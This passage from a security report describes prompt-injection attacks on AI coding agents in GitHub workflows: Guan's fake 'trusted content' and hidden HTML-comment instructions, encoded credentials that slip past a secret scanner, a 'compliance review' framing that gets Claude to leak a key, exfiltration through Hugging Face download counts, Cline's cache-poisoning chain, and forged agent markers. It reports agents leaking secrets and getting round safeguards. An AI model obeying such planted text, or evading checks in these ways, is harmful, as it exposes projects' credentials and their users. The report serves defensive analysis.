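In *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds*, a report for The Register, Lyons (2026) adds that the attacker could then change the title back, close the pull request and delete the bot's comment. Deleting someone else's comment requires write permission, so the attacker would probably need a stolen token that still worked.

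Google's Gemini CLI Action put an issue's title, body and comments into the prompt. Guan and his colleagues added a fake section of "trusted content" after the real material, stating that Gemini was in a safe environment and could share its key. The only safeguards were the model's own caution and its safety instructions. The fake section overrode both, and Gemini posted the key in a public comment.

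GitHub's Copilot agent was better protected. It works on an issue only after someone assigns it, so the attacker had to get a person in the project to do that. Guan wrote an issue with a harmless visible request and hid the real instructions in an HTML comment. GitHub had also built three protections around the model, and each of them failed for a different reason:

- **The environment filter** removed credentials from the agent's shell. They remained in the parent process and in the process that ran Copilot's connector, and the shell could inspect both.
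- **The secret scanner** checked the agent's commit for the usual forms of GitHub tokens. Copilot had encoded the data, so the scanner found no match.
- **The firewall** restricted outgoing connections but had to allow GitHub, where Copilot delivers its work.

Copilot therefore opened a pull request with a file containing four encoded credentials, and the attacker only had to download the file and decode them.

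Guan concludes that the underlying fault is architectural, because these agents process strangers' text in the same place where they have powerful tools and valuable secrets. His best evidence is the Copilot case, where GitHub had defenses well beyond instructions to the model, but the credentials were still on the machine where the agent ran commands.

### Bounties without advisories

All three vendors confirmed the reports and paid for them, but they judged the problem very differently.

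| Vendor | Assessment | Bounty | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Critical, 9.4 out of 10, raised from 9.3 | $100 | Blocked the program used to list processes and added a warning to the documentation |
| Google | Accepted the report | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the system prompt |
| GitHub | First closed the report as a known issue without significant risk | $500 | Called it an architectural limitation and said it was exploring further restrictions |

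Anthropic replied that the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". In its documentation, it tells projects to use the action only on trusted pull requests and to require approval for all outside contributors. But pull requests from strangers are the ones many projects would most want reviewed for security.

GitHub could not reproduce the attack at first, but it reopened the report after Guan extracted the filter's code from the Copilot program and showed that GitHub had meant to keep these credentials from the agent. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* mentions a GitHub roadmap from March 2026 that includes narrower access to secrets and a firewall for outgoing connections in Actions.

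Anthropic and Google made narrow repairs. In an update to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, Guan says that Google's agent kept the same tools, and that Anthropic banned one program instead of allowing only the programs a security review needs. He says an agent can get the same information without the banned program. His view that the attack still works in principle is plausible, but he did not attempt a full bypass of Anthropic's fix.

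None of the three vendors published an advisory or assigned a CVE, the public identifier that lets people track a vulnerability, and none answered Lyons's questions. The lack of notice matters most to projects that pin an action to an exact version. Pinning prevents anyone from slipping altered code into a project's workflow, but it also blocks fixes. Guan told Lyons that he knew some users had pinned vulnerable versions and might never find out. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* explains that scanners can't flag a flaw that has no CVE, and that security teams have nothing to track without an advisory. GitHub runs the Copilot agent on its own infrastructure, however, so it can presumably fix that agent for all users at once.

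The Next Web partly excuses the vendors on the grounds that nobody has established how to disclose flaws that lie partly in a model's behaviour. Later disclosures weaken that excuse. Google issued an advisory for Gemini CLI before the end of April, and Anthropic had a CVE for Claude Code by June, both for attacks that also began with planted text.

### A sandbox around one tool but not another

In June 2026, Microsoft described a gap in Claude Code Action that a stranger could exploit only if the project let people without write access start the agent. Anthropic had anticipated the danger of that setting. When a project enabled it, Claude Code automatically removed credentials from the environment of shell commands and could run those commands in a sandbox.

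The tool Claude uses to read files had no such protection. It ran inside the main Claude Code process, which had the Anthropic key in its environment. Linux exposes each process's environment as a file, so Claude could read the key without using the shell.

Microsoft's planted text presented the task as a compliance review and told Claude to leave out the key's recognisable beginning. This got around Claude's tendency to withhold credentials and kept GitHub's scanner from detecting the key. Depending on the workflow, an attacker could then have the agent post the rest of the key in a comment or send it to an outside server, or could read it in the job's log if the project published the agent's full output.

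Microsoft demonstrated all this in a test workflow it had set up itself. It reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May in Claude Code 2.1.128, which blocks reads of some sensitive system files.

The researchers first let an AI model probe the system from the outside, but after an hour it had found nothing useful. They succeeded when they gave the model the program's code and directed its work. A determined attacker could do the same, because anyone can download the code.

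### Repeated repairs at Anthropic and Google

Novee, an automated security testing company, presented another set of attacks at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the company found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories, with the agents in their default configurations. Anthropic's workflow had presumably changed one default to let outsiders start the agent, since the action's actor check would otherwise have stopped a stranger's issue from triggering it. For Google, the researchers used the settings that Google recommended for workflows that process untrusted text.

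#### Claude Code

Novee showed that one malicious issue could lead Claude to run an attacker's commands on the runner, read arbitrary files and leak GitHub and Anthropic credentials. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、Google、OpenAIのコーディングエージェントに重大な脆弱性 認証情報窃取などの恐れ* (2026) reports three flaws in Claude Code.

Anthropic patched the vulnerabilities over several rounds and paid a bounty each time. Novee's Elad Meged says in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) that each patch closed the specific hole but also showed him where the new boundary lay and where to look next. By the last round, he was getting secrets out with no connection to an attacker's server, no written output and no trace in the logs.

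The only one of these flaws with a CVE involves an exit channel that fits his description. Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages normally asks permission before contacting a new site, but Anthropic had pre-approved all of huggingface.co, where anyone can publish files. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), the official record of the flaw, explains that Hugging Face counts requests for certain files as downloads. An attacker could therefore publish a set of files, have Claude request some of them in a pattern that encoded a secret, and read the secret from the download counts.

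OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, lists the flaw's severity as 6.0 out of 10, or "medium". Guan's attack scored 9.4. This flaw probably scored lower because it only gave an attacker a way to send data out. The attacker still had to get text into Claude's context and get Claude to access a secret. A June assessment in the MITRE record found no exploitation.

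Anthropic closed the channel in Claude Code 2.1.163. According to the advisory in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-50594*, users with automatic updates already have the fix, and those who update manually are advised to install the latest version.

Other companies can also use a CVE to check their own products. Red Hat discloses in *CVE-2026-54316* that its OpenShift Dev Spaces product includes Claude Code 2.1.138 and that it has deferred the fix. That version includes the fix for Microsoft's finding but not the fix for this one. Red Hat's customers can look this up, whereas users of Claude Code Security Review had no equivalent record for Guan's attack.

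#### Gemini CLI

Google rated Novee's finding 10.0, the highest possible score. OffSeq's *Gemini CLI Vulnerability Could Have Led to Code Execution, Supply Chain Attack* describes two weaknesses. Gemini CLI did not properly enforce the operator's list of allowed commands. When it ran unattended, it also trusted its working folder, including any configuration there. An attacker could therefore use a public issue to make the agent run commands outside the list.

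SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that the attack obtained credentials by reading the parent process's environment. With the right token, an attacker could have pushed malicious code to Gemini CLI's main branch and reached everyone who installed the program. Google had already repaired the triage workflow in this repository after PromptPwnd, an earlier attack that used only permitted commands, whereas this one bypassed the list of permitted commands.

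Google released Gemini CLI 0.39.1 and updated its GitHub action on 24 April 2026, more than three months before the conference. Google said in its advisory, quoted in CSO Online's *Max-severity RCE flaw found in Google Gemini CLI* (2026), that the updates "harden workspace trust and tool allowlisting". Underhill describes the new trust model as a breaking change, so some existing workflows may have stopped working until their authors adjusted them. Novee also reported a flaw in OpenAI's Codex that let planted instructions persist from one stage of a workflow to the next.

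Meged prefers Google's approach to Anthropic's. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of bad faith, but he argues that paying for one bypass at a time encourages a vendor to consider a problem closed while the underlying weakness remains. The other disclosures partly support him. Researchers recovered credentials from a process outside the agent's shell in Copilot, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, so this weakness isn't limited to one vendor's code. But Google's broader fix is still unproven, because nobody has yet reported a comparable series of attempts against the new version.

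### Running up the bill

An attacker can also cost a project money without stealing anything. Model providers charge for the text a model reads and writes, so every run a stranger starts adds to the project's bill. In a "denial of wallet" attack, the attacker makes these runs as frequent or as expensive as possible.

Isbarov and colleagues confirmed such an attack in workflows built on each of the four agents they tested. A refusal may make the run cheaper, but the project still pays, because the model has to read the request and the rest of its input before it can refuse. Taking away the agent's tools doesn't prevent the charge either, because the provider still bills for the call. The project avoids the charge only if something stops the run before it calls the model.

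A volunteer project would probably feel the expense of these runs sooner than a company would. The cost per run depends on the model, the length of the material and the number of steps the harness allows. A hundred pull requests from one stranger would attract attention, so the attacker would have to spread them over several accounts or accept that a maintainer would soon intervene. A project can limit its losses with a spending cap at the provider, but once the attacker has used up the budget, the agent also stops working for honest contributors.

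A stolen provider key can be much more expensive, because its holder can call the model directly, without opening any pull requests.

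## From one issue title to a poisoned software release

An attacker who steers an agent can sometimes reach credentials that the agent was never given. On 17 February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, on npm, the public registry developers use to install JavaScript software. Until 9 February, Cline had used an agent to sort its new issues. The agent's job had no publishing credentials, but it shared a store of files with a job that did.

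### A triage job with few permissions

Security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness in late December 2025, days after Cline had added the triage workflow. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) explains that the workflow was set to allow any user, so it ran Claude whenever anyone opened an issue. The workflow copied the issue's title into the prompt and gave Claude tools to run shell commands, edit files and fetch web pages.

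Khan tested the first step in a copy of the repository, using his own Anthropic key. His issue title resembled an error message and asked Claude to install a helper package before continuing. Installing a package can run a script that comes with it, so Claude ran an outsider's code without seeing what it did. Claude complied in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many he made.

The model was Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant in Gray Swan's competition. But participants there had to make it do something plainly harmful, while Khan used the issue title to request something developers do every day.

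The job's repository token could read the code and write to issues, but could not push changes. Khan identified the Anthropic key as the only secret directly at risk. Someone who looked only at this job would probably have expected an attack to cost Cline some money and perhaps leave some issues tampered with.

### How the build cache connected two jobs

To build a program like Cline, a workflow first has to download many packages written by other people. It can save them in a build cache, which GitHub keeps between runs, and restore them next time instead of downloading them again. Each entry in the cache has a key that serves as its name.

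Cline published a test version every night. The nightly workflow made its cache keys from the operating system's name and a fingerprint of the file that lists the required package versions. If the list had not changed, the key stayed the same and the workflow reused the saved files. The fingerprint did not cover the saved files, so a matching key did not prove that they were genuine.

The triage job could write to the same cache. At the time, GitHub gave every workflow run a credential for reading and writing the cache, even if the workflow did not use caching. This credential was separate from the repository token. The triage job and the nightly release both ran on the default branch, where all runs shared one set of cache entries. Restricting the triage job's repository token therefore did not stop it from writing cache entries that the release job could read.

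In cache poisoning, an attacker saves altered files under a key that a later job will look for. GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing entry, and the triage job had no permission to delete one. But GitHub removes the least recently used entries when a repository exceeds its storage limit. An attacker could fill the cache until GitHub removed the genuine entries, then save altered files under the same keys. Khan says this became much easier in November 2025, when GitHub began removing entries immediately instead of once a day.

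The next nightly release would then restore the altered files and run the attacker's code in a job that held Cline's publishing tokens. Those tokens were for npm and two editor extension stores, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX.

Cline's production release workflow did not restore anything from the cache, but this gave little protection because the nightly tokens could also publish production versions. The extension stores tie a token to a publisher, and Cline used the same publisher for nightly and production releases. On npm, it used the same package for both. Cline told Khan that production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but anyone who stole a token could bypass that process by publishing directly to the registry.

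### Report, response and publication

The dates below come from Khan and from Cline's own account, Rizwan's *Post-mortem* (2026). Times are US Pacific.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately through GitHub and by email |
| 8 January to 7 February | Khan tries three more times and gets no substantive reply |
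| 31 January to 3 February | Cline's nightly release runs fail in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes; Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes and starts replacing credentials |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline; he passes this on |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has replaced all its publishing credentials |
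| 17 February, 3:26 am | An unknown person publishes Cline 2.3.0 on npm |
| 17 February, 11:23 am | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |
| 17 February, 11:30 am | Cline marks 2.3.0 as deprecated |

Cline replaced its tokens for the two extension stores on 9 February, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. It then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page did not list the exposed one.

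The anonymous message gave Cline a reason to check again. In its reply to Khan on 11 February, Cline cited an audit of its releases, including all 41 npm versions, that had found nothing unauthorised. Such an audit can show that nobody has yet published a bad version, but not whether a stolen token still works. Cline could have found that out by trying the old token.

grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, a security vendor's account, says that Cline discovered the mistake on 11 February and replaced the credentials again. Cline's correction to Khan contradicts this. It says that the exposed token remained active until someone used it on 17 February.

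The program in the unauthorised package was byte-for-byte identical to the previous version's. The attacker had only changed the version number and added a script that npm ran during installation. The script installed the latest version of OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent that Cline's users had not asked for.

The package remained the current version for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports roughly 4,000 downloads, citing the security company StepSecurity, and says Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Fewer machines may have been affected, because download counts can include automated builds and repeat downloads.

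Rizwan describes the effect on users as low, and says that nobody accessed their data and the code editor extensions were unaffected. That is a fair description of this package, but if the attacker had chosen a different script, it could have stolen credentials from the machines that installed it. The attack could also have reached far more users than the 4,000 downloads suggest, since Cline had recently announced five million installs and the credentials stolen from Cline could have included those for its editor extension.

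Cline issued a security advisory for the unauthorised package, and the advisory is reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026). Scanners can use it to identify version 2.3.0. Its title and summary are about the package, so it might not alert another project that had copied the same kind of triage workflow.

### What is known about the attacker's route

Cline confirms that an outsider could have followed the route Khan described and that someone used its exposed npm token to publish the package. How that person obtained the token is less certain.

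The failed nightly runs suggest somebody had tampered with the cache. In several of them, the final clean-up step of GitHub's checkout component failed without printing anything. Khan says this is extremely rare in normal use but is a known sign of a cache-poisoning tool he had published. At least one restored cache entry also seems to have lacked the packages it should have contained.

The attacker had to run code in one of Cline's workflows to tamper with the cache. Khan calls the triage workflow the "most obvious path" but says it is unclear whether the attacker started there. He only presumes that whoever published the package exploited the same weakness. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done and says "a third party" published the package. Neither account identifies a malicious issue or a record of Claude following instructions in one.

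Snyk's later report, *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), states as fact that the unknown actor exploited the same flaw. grith adds that this person found Khan's demonstration in his test repository and used it against Cline, but neither Khan nor Rizwan confirms this. The triage agent remains the most likely entry point, since anyone could reach it and the signs of tampering appeared while it was running. Still, the incident is stronger evidence of a stolen publishing token than of a successful prompt injection.

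### Where one change would have stopped it

Assuming the attacker did start with the triage agent, Cline or GitHub could have broken the chain at any of these steps.

| Step | Change that would have broken the chain |
|---|---|
| A stranger's issue starts the agent | Keep the default requirement for write access |
| The title enters the agent's prompt | Send the title to a model with no tools |
| Claude runs the outsider's code | Withhold the shell |
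| The triage job alters the shared cache | Give jobs that outsiders can start read-only access to it |
| The release job restores the altered files | Use no cache in jobs that hold publishing credentials |
| A nightly token can publish production versions | Use a separate publisher and package for nightly releases |
| The stolen token still works eight days after the disclosure | Test the old token after revoking it |

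The change to nightly releases would have limited the attack to people who installed test versions, but it would not have prevented the theft. The first change would have taken away most of the benefit Cline got from automatic triage. Removing the cache from release jobs only adds some download time. Khan recommends it, arguing that the integrity of a release matters more than saving a few minutes.

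Cline removed its AI triage workflows and stopped using the cache in jobs with publishing credentials. It also replaced its stored npm token with short-lived credentials that npm issues to a particular workflow run.

GitHub later closed this route for other projects. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), a workflow run now gets read-only access to the default branch's cache if someone other than a collaborator can trigger the event that starts it. The announcement does not mention new issues, but they meet its conditions. GitHub has since added a `cache-mode` setting that lets projects restrict the cache for a single workflow or job.

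The automatic rule depends on the event that starts the run, regardless of whose text the run reads. GitHub still gives scheduled workflows full access to the cache, so an agent that reads the day's new issues every night could write to the shared cache after reading strangers' text, unless the project also uses the new setting.

### A similar chain at OpenAI

In November 2026, Worty and Madder of the security company Depi described a similar route to OpenAI's Codex package, which developers download millions of times a month (*Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining*). The attack starts with a malicious issue and an agent that labels new issues. OpenAI's workflow allowed any user to start this agent. The attacker then escapes the agent's sandbox, steals the run's tokens and poisons a cache.

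In the last stage, the attacker would have obtained a short-lived publishing credential through one of OpenAI's workflows. Cline adopted the same kind of credential after its incident, but a short lifetime offers little protection against someone who can run code in the workflow that is allowed to publish.

The complete chain remains unproven. Antipov (2026) notes in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* that Depi ran commands and extracted tokens only in its own test environment and did not publish a malicious version. Depi also tested the sandbox escape in a mode that let the agent write to its workspace, whereas OpenAI's public configuration was read-only. GitHub's June 2026 change further restricts the cache-poisoning stage.

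OpenAI replaced the labelling agent with a direct call to a model that has no tools for running commands. A malicious issue may still get the wrong label, but the model can no longer run code that alters a cache.

### Instructions left for the next agent

A job can also pass an attack to a later job in plain text. In August 2026, Novee presented flaws including one in the workflow that OpenAI used to find duplicate issues in the Codex repository. SC Media reports that an attacker could use one agent run to create a malicious file that manipulated a second agent.

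Mynavi News identifies the file as AGENTS.md, Codex's configuration file. The file should have been read-only, but a mistake in the condition meant to enforce this let an attacker change it. The second agent could then receive text from an outsider's issue as guidance from the project's owner.

This carry-over doesn't require a shared build cache or a stolen credential. The attacker has to influence two agents, but the second receives the text through a configuration file, the route that worked far more often in GitInject's tests. A request to save notes in a file may also look less suspicious to the first agent than a request to reveal a key.

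The damage depends on what the second agent can do. An agent that only identifies duplicates might dismiss a genuine bug report, while one that can change code could do much more damage. Published accounts of the Codex flaw describe an attacker controlling the second agent's instructions but don't mention stolen credentials. OpenAI fixed the flaw before Novee presented it, but Novee says more than 100 public repositories have configurations similar to those it attacked across the three vendors.

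Mynavi News relays advice to give each stage its own writable workspace and to treat workflow-generated files as untrusted until verified. A separate workspace would have broken this chain if the workflow did not copy the altered file into it.

### Permissions that a job can borrow

Both Cline's job and OpenAI's could affect more than their own permissions suggested. To assess such a job, a maintainer has to follow what it leaves behind:

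1. List the job's own credentials and permissions.
2. List everything it can write that will remain after it finishes. This includes cache entries, files in a shared workspace, issue labels and comments, and artifacts, which are files that a workflow uploads for people or other workflows to download.
3. Find every job or agent that later uses any of these, and add its permissions to the list.
4. Repeat the process for those jobs until it adds nothing new.

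Cline's triage job has read access to the code, write access to issues and an Anthropic key. It also shares a cache with the nightly release, which holds three publishing tokens that can also publish production versions. An agent meant to sort bug reports could therefore affect the software that Cline's users install.

This method gives an upper limit on the danger, because a later job may use a file safely. For example, a program that only counts the lines in a text file won't follow instructions in it. A job that runs restored files is at much greater risk, and so is an agent that reads the text. Maintainers can remove a path from the list if the later job verifies what it receives, but a cache key like Cline's isn't verification because it doesn't identify who saved the files.

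## How often such attacks are tried, and on whom

The best evidence on how often outsiders try to hijack coding agents is the census by Nakibly and Babo, researchers at the security company Radware. They found 43 attacks in about 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, or about one in 3.3 million items.

### From 142.7 million items to 43 attacks

About two thirds of the material was a complete record of the public issues and pull requests that people and bots opened from June to September 2026. The rest came from GH Archive, a public but incomplete log of GitHub events. This extended the search back to August 2025 and included comments as well.

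Nakibly and Babo searched one month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases typical of these attacks, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. They got 123 candidates, of which 116 were false alarms. Many of these came from people discussing prompt injection or reporting vulnerabilities, and others were ordinary English that happened to match. A phrase search also misses attacks that use other words or other languages. The researchers therefore looked for hidden text instead, collecting HTML comments regardless of their content, and then narrowed the results in steps.

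| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments scanned | 142,716,078 |
| Contain hidden text, apart from common machine markers | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a small, fast language model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model | 13,141 |
| Contain more than text from the project's own templates | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by people as addressed to AI | 2,281 |
| Attacks | 43 |

The template step removed 60 per cent of what the stronger model had kept. Many projects give contributors a form to fill in, with guidance in HTML comments, and GitHub copies the form into each new issue or pull request. The guidance looks like text the contributor hid. Without this step, the researchers would have blamed thousands of contributors for text that the projects had written.

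People then reviewed every remaining item. They counted a text as an attack if it was meant to make someone else's agent act against the interests of that person or project. They left out owners' tests of their own agents.

The reviewers rejected most of the items that the stronger model had called attacks, and they found 11 of the 43 real attacks under a milder heading. The models probably also discarded some attacks at earlier steps, but nobody reviewed the discarded items.

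### What the attackers wanted and whom they chose

The total of 43 includes the eleven bait issues that one account filed in its own repositories on a single day in June 2026. Each contained an instruction for any agent working on it to first star the account's repositories and follow the account. The attacker owned those repositories, so these cases are not zero-privilege attacks, and they distort the overall percentages. The right-hand column below excludes them.

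| | All 43 attacks | Without the bait issues (32) |
|---|---|---|
| Steal secrets | 19 (44%) | 19 (59%) |
| Use the agent for a side job | 16 (37%) | 5 (16%) |
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 (19%) | 8 (25%) |
| Address a particular kind of agent that the project runs | 24 (56%) | 24 (75%) |
| Target one of six large vendors | 19 (44%) | 19 (59%) |
| Name the agent's real tools or output fields | 9 (21%) | 9 (28%) |
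| Still readable on 10 November 2026 | 34 (79%) | 30 (94%) |

The six vendors are Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Elastic. All 17 attacks on triage agents were in their repositories. Nakibly and Babo suggest that attackers chose these companies because they adopted AI triage early and in public. That is plausible. If so, the figures partly reflect where attackers could easily find a triage agent in 2026, and attacks might spread to other projects as more of them install one.

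Nine of the attacks used names of tools and output fields that appear only in a project's workflow definition, so the attackers had read it first. All nine targeted triage agents in Google's or Microsoft's projects. In three of them, on the same day in August, the attacker posted fake operating instructions in a Microsoft repository, telling the triage agent to change the labels on a different pull request and conceal the change.

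Attackers also targeted obscure projects. Of the 25 attacked repositories that still existed in November, six had more than 10,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) and 12 had fewer than ten. One repository with no stars received an issue with instructions for Claude Code to read the project's secret settings and contact an outside server. Such an attack requires only that a developer ask an agent to look at the issue, so the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the project.

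The number of attacks shows no clear trend, but the monthly counts are too small to rule out a rise or a fall. Excluding the bait issues, Nakibly and Babo found four attacks in June, five in July, eight in August and four in September, while the monthly number of new issues and pull requests on GitHub grew by 55 per cent.

By November, only one attacked project, Microsoft's wassette, had removed an attack. Maintainers had closed some of the other issues, but closing an issue leaves its text in place. An agent that searches old issues for duplicates could still read it, perhaps after the project has switched to a cheaper model or given the agent more tools.

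### Attackers and researchers

Some of the 43 attacks were probably security research. Six would have sent data to services that record any request they receive, which researchers often use to prove that an attack worked. Several of the target projects also pay for vulnerability reports. The accounts that posted the attacks were mostly years old, which fits either a researcher or a criminal who wanted to look established.

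Nakibly and Babo excluded 11 items that were recognisably tests and could do no harm, such as one that sends data to an address that cannot receive it. They kept attacks whose author claimed to be testing, because anyone can claim that, and attacks that used recording services, because a real secret sent there is just as exposed. This is a reasonable way to count the attacks a project's agent has to withstand, but a poor way to count criminals. Without the bait issues and the six probes, 26 attacks remain, and some of those may also be research.

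The count also doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded, because the researchers recorded what people posted but did not observe what the targeted agents did. When they replayed the attacks offline on five current models, only the smallest model obeyed any of them.

### Projects that hide messages to their own agents

Nakibly and Babo found hidden text addressed to AI, but only 2 per cent of the items are attacks. In 374 items, the text steers what an AI writes, for example by asking a reviewer to comment in Japanese. Another 345 restrict other people's agents, often by telling them to leave a section of a form to the human contributor. The remaining 1,519, two thirds of the total, are markers or instructions that 178 projects wrote for their own agents.

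In a project called aidevops, for instance, several agents share a list of issues and have to avoid working on the same one. Before taking an issue, an agent posts a hidden claim with its name, the time and a random number. It waits eight seconds and rereads the thread, and the agent with the earliest claim gets the issue. Other projects use markers to record how far a task has progressed or which agent should take it next. A language model reads the marker in 986 cases, while in the other 533 an ordinary script reads it and directs the agents.

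Between June and September 2026, the practice grew from 1.9 to 10.1 items per million new issues and pull requests, and the number of projects doing it each month rose from 11 to 69. Most of these projects are small and built around agents, and the typical one has a single star. Five projects account for 56 per cent of the markers.

Any commenter can imitate a marker, so a forged claim might make a project's agents ignore a bug report. A forged approval could do more harm if it led an agent or script to merge a stranger's code. Of the 47 markers that record an approval or something similar, 28 follow the format of one family of tools, so one flaw in how those tools read markers could affect several projects.

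No attack in the census copied a project's real markers, so this danger is still a prediction. Microsoft's agent-framework was the only repository that had both attacks and its own markers, and the attacker there invented a format instead of imitating the project's.

Nakibly and Babo recommend that every project accept markers only from its own bots and trusted accounts. This should affect few markers, since project insiders and the projects' own bots wrote about 97 per cent of those in the census. A list of named accounts would probably work better than GitHub's author association, because GitHub labels organisation members only as contributors if their membership is private.

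Checking who wrote a message does not help if an attacker gets a trusted agent to write a false one. Someone tried something similar in June 2026, in a pull request to Google's Agent Development Kit. Hidden text told the triage agent to post a comment saying that the project's bot had verified the pull request. If the agent had obeyed, the comment would have come from the agent's account and passed an author check. Nakibly and Babo advise projects to grant permissions through a visible label or status that only maintainers can set. That would also stop this attack, as long as the agent cannot set the label or status.

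### What the census misses

Nakibly and Babo counted only hidden text. They left out instructions in plain view, as well as those in commit messages, code and agents' configuration files. This matters because attackers don't need to hide their instructions. The census would miss Khan's instruction to Cline's triage agent, which he put in a visible issue title, and the most successful route in the GitInject tests, which was a configuration file in a pull request.

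The phrase search gives a rough idea of how common visible attacks are. All but seven of its 123 matches in a month were false alarms, so attacks that use the familiar wording also seem to be rare. But the search would miss an instruction written like an ordinary error message, as Khan's was.

The data on hidden text is least complete for comments, because the researchers had only GH Archive's thin sample of them. The archive also lacks the text of pull requests after 9 October 2025, almost eight months before the complete record begins. In the complete record, 28 of the 32 attacks were in issues and four were in pull requests, so attackers do seem to prefer issues.

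For these reasons, 43 is a minimum. The true number could be several times higher and still be tiny compared with the 142.7 million items searched.

### Attacks on the same workflows without an agent

Outsiders also attack GitHub workflows with older methods that don't need an AI agent. In their review, Nakibly and Babo set aside 30 hidden texts that attempted ordinary script injection, which a more cautious model would not prevent.

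A campaign in September 2026 seems to have been of this kind. rulestack's *83 hidden commands in GitHub issues and PRs targeted CI* reports that the commands targeted 61 repositories and exploited a mistake in the projects' workflows. If that count is right, this one campaign involved more posts and more repositories than all the attacks on agents in the census, which covers about 13 months. Adding the two together would give a misleading picture of prompt injection.

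The hackerbot-claw attacks are also easy to misread, because the AI was on the attacker's side. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) describes a GitHub account that called itself an autonomous security research agent. Between 21 and 28 February 2026, the account attacked workflows in several major open-source projects, ran its own code in some of them and stole credentials that had write permissions.

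The bot exploited conventional weaknesses. StepSecurity describes a workflow that any GitHub user could start by commenting a version command on a pull request. The workflow then downloaded the fork's code and ran a script that the bot had altered. In a Microsoft repository, the bot hid its commands in a branch name. A poorly written script can execute a branch name as code, though prompt injection through branch names is so far only hypothetical.

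Attackers with stolen credentials work on a much larger scale. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* (November 2026) reported that someone had used 4,837 compromised accounts to open test pull requests in 61,764 repositories. In more than 1,800 of them, malware ran and sent secrets to the attacker. This was not a zero-privilege attack, since the stolen credentials already gave write access. But it suggests that so few people try to trick agents partly because attackers who want a project's secrets already have other methods that work on many projects at once.

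### Counting workflows is not counting targets

The number of attempts also depends on how many agents a stranger can reach, which none of these studies measured directly. The available figures are counts of workflow files that mention an AI action. Isbarov and colleagues found roughly 30,300 for Claude Code Action in September 2026, and an undated Wiz study found over 12,000 for Claude and over 1,000 for Gemini. Wiz's count is probably earlier, which would mean that use of the Claude action has grown quickly, though the two teams may have counted differently.

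Most of these files may not be open to outsiders, since the actions from Anthropic and OpenAI check for write access by default. Some workflows run only on a schedule or when a maintainer starts them, and some files are in abandoned repositories. Google's action has no check of its own, so a file that mentions it is more likely to be open to outsiders than one that mentions Anthropic's or OpenAI's, though far fewer files mention Google's.

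Isbarov and colleagues claim too much when they infer, from counts based on searches for an action's name, that the configurations they tested are deployed in thousands of public repositories. They tested workflows that an outsider's contribution can start without anyone's approval, and a search for the name can't show how many workflows are set up that way.

The counts also leave out many agents that strangers' text can reach, including the assistants developers run in their editors, agents on vendors' own servers and smaller review tools. They cover public GitHub repositories and three vendors' actions.

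Wiz found unsafe settings in real projects and reported some of them to the maintainers. It says the affected repositories have more than 200,000 stars in total. The problem therefore reaches well-known software, but it may not affect many projects. Two projects the size of Codex and Gemini CLI, whose repositories each have over 100,000 stars, would be enough to reach that total.

A proper estimate would require checking which events start each workflow, who is allowed to start it, what credentials it holds and what tools its agent has.

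### Rare on average, common for a few

The rate of one attack per 3.3 million items is an average over all of GitHub, including a vast number of projects with no agent to attack. It is a poor guide to the risk for a famous project whose agent responds to strangers.

Google's Gemini CLI repository received four of the 43 attacks. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in a single sequence, so the numbers give a rough rate of attack for that repository. The first of the four was number 21573, in March 2026, and the last was number 28901, in August. Three attacks in the 7,328 numbers after the first is about one in 2,400, more than a thousand times the average for GitHub. That rate is somewhat too high, because the period was chosen to end with an attack, and two of the three were consecutive issues that may have come from the same person. Still, the maintainers of such a project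 should expect attempts every few months. Microsoft's agent-framework received three attacks within ten days.

For most other projects, prompt injection by outsiders is currently a small risk compared with stolen credentials and badly written workflow scripts. A project with no agent that reads public text is not directly exposed, but it may depend on software from a project that has one.

These low numbers may rise. A hidden comment is free to post, and hackerbot-claw suggests that software can already find and attack vulnerable workflows with little human effort. An attacker could use similar software to read public workflow files and write a separate message for each project's agent. But attackers will probably put effort into this only if they gain from it, and the public record contains little proof that they have. Even in the Cline incident, the most serious case so far, nobody has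 confirmed that the intruder got in through the triage agent.

The number of attempts is also a poor measure of the damage they could do. The attackers in the census concentrated on companies whose tools developers install millions of times, and one successful attack on such a company's project could affect far more people than thousands of attacks on small projects.

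## Controls in the workflow and what they stop

Through the workflow file and the repository's settings, maintainers can remove most of the conditions for a successful attack that don't depend on the attacker or the model. They can't choose who attacks them, and they can only partly influence whether a model follows an attacker's instructions. The table lists the main controls, the condition each one removes or weakens, and the largest gap it leaves.

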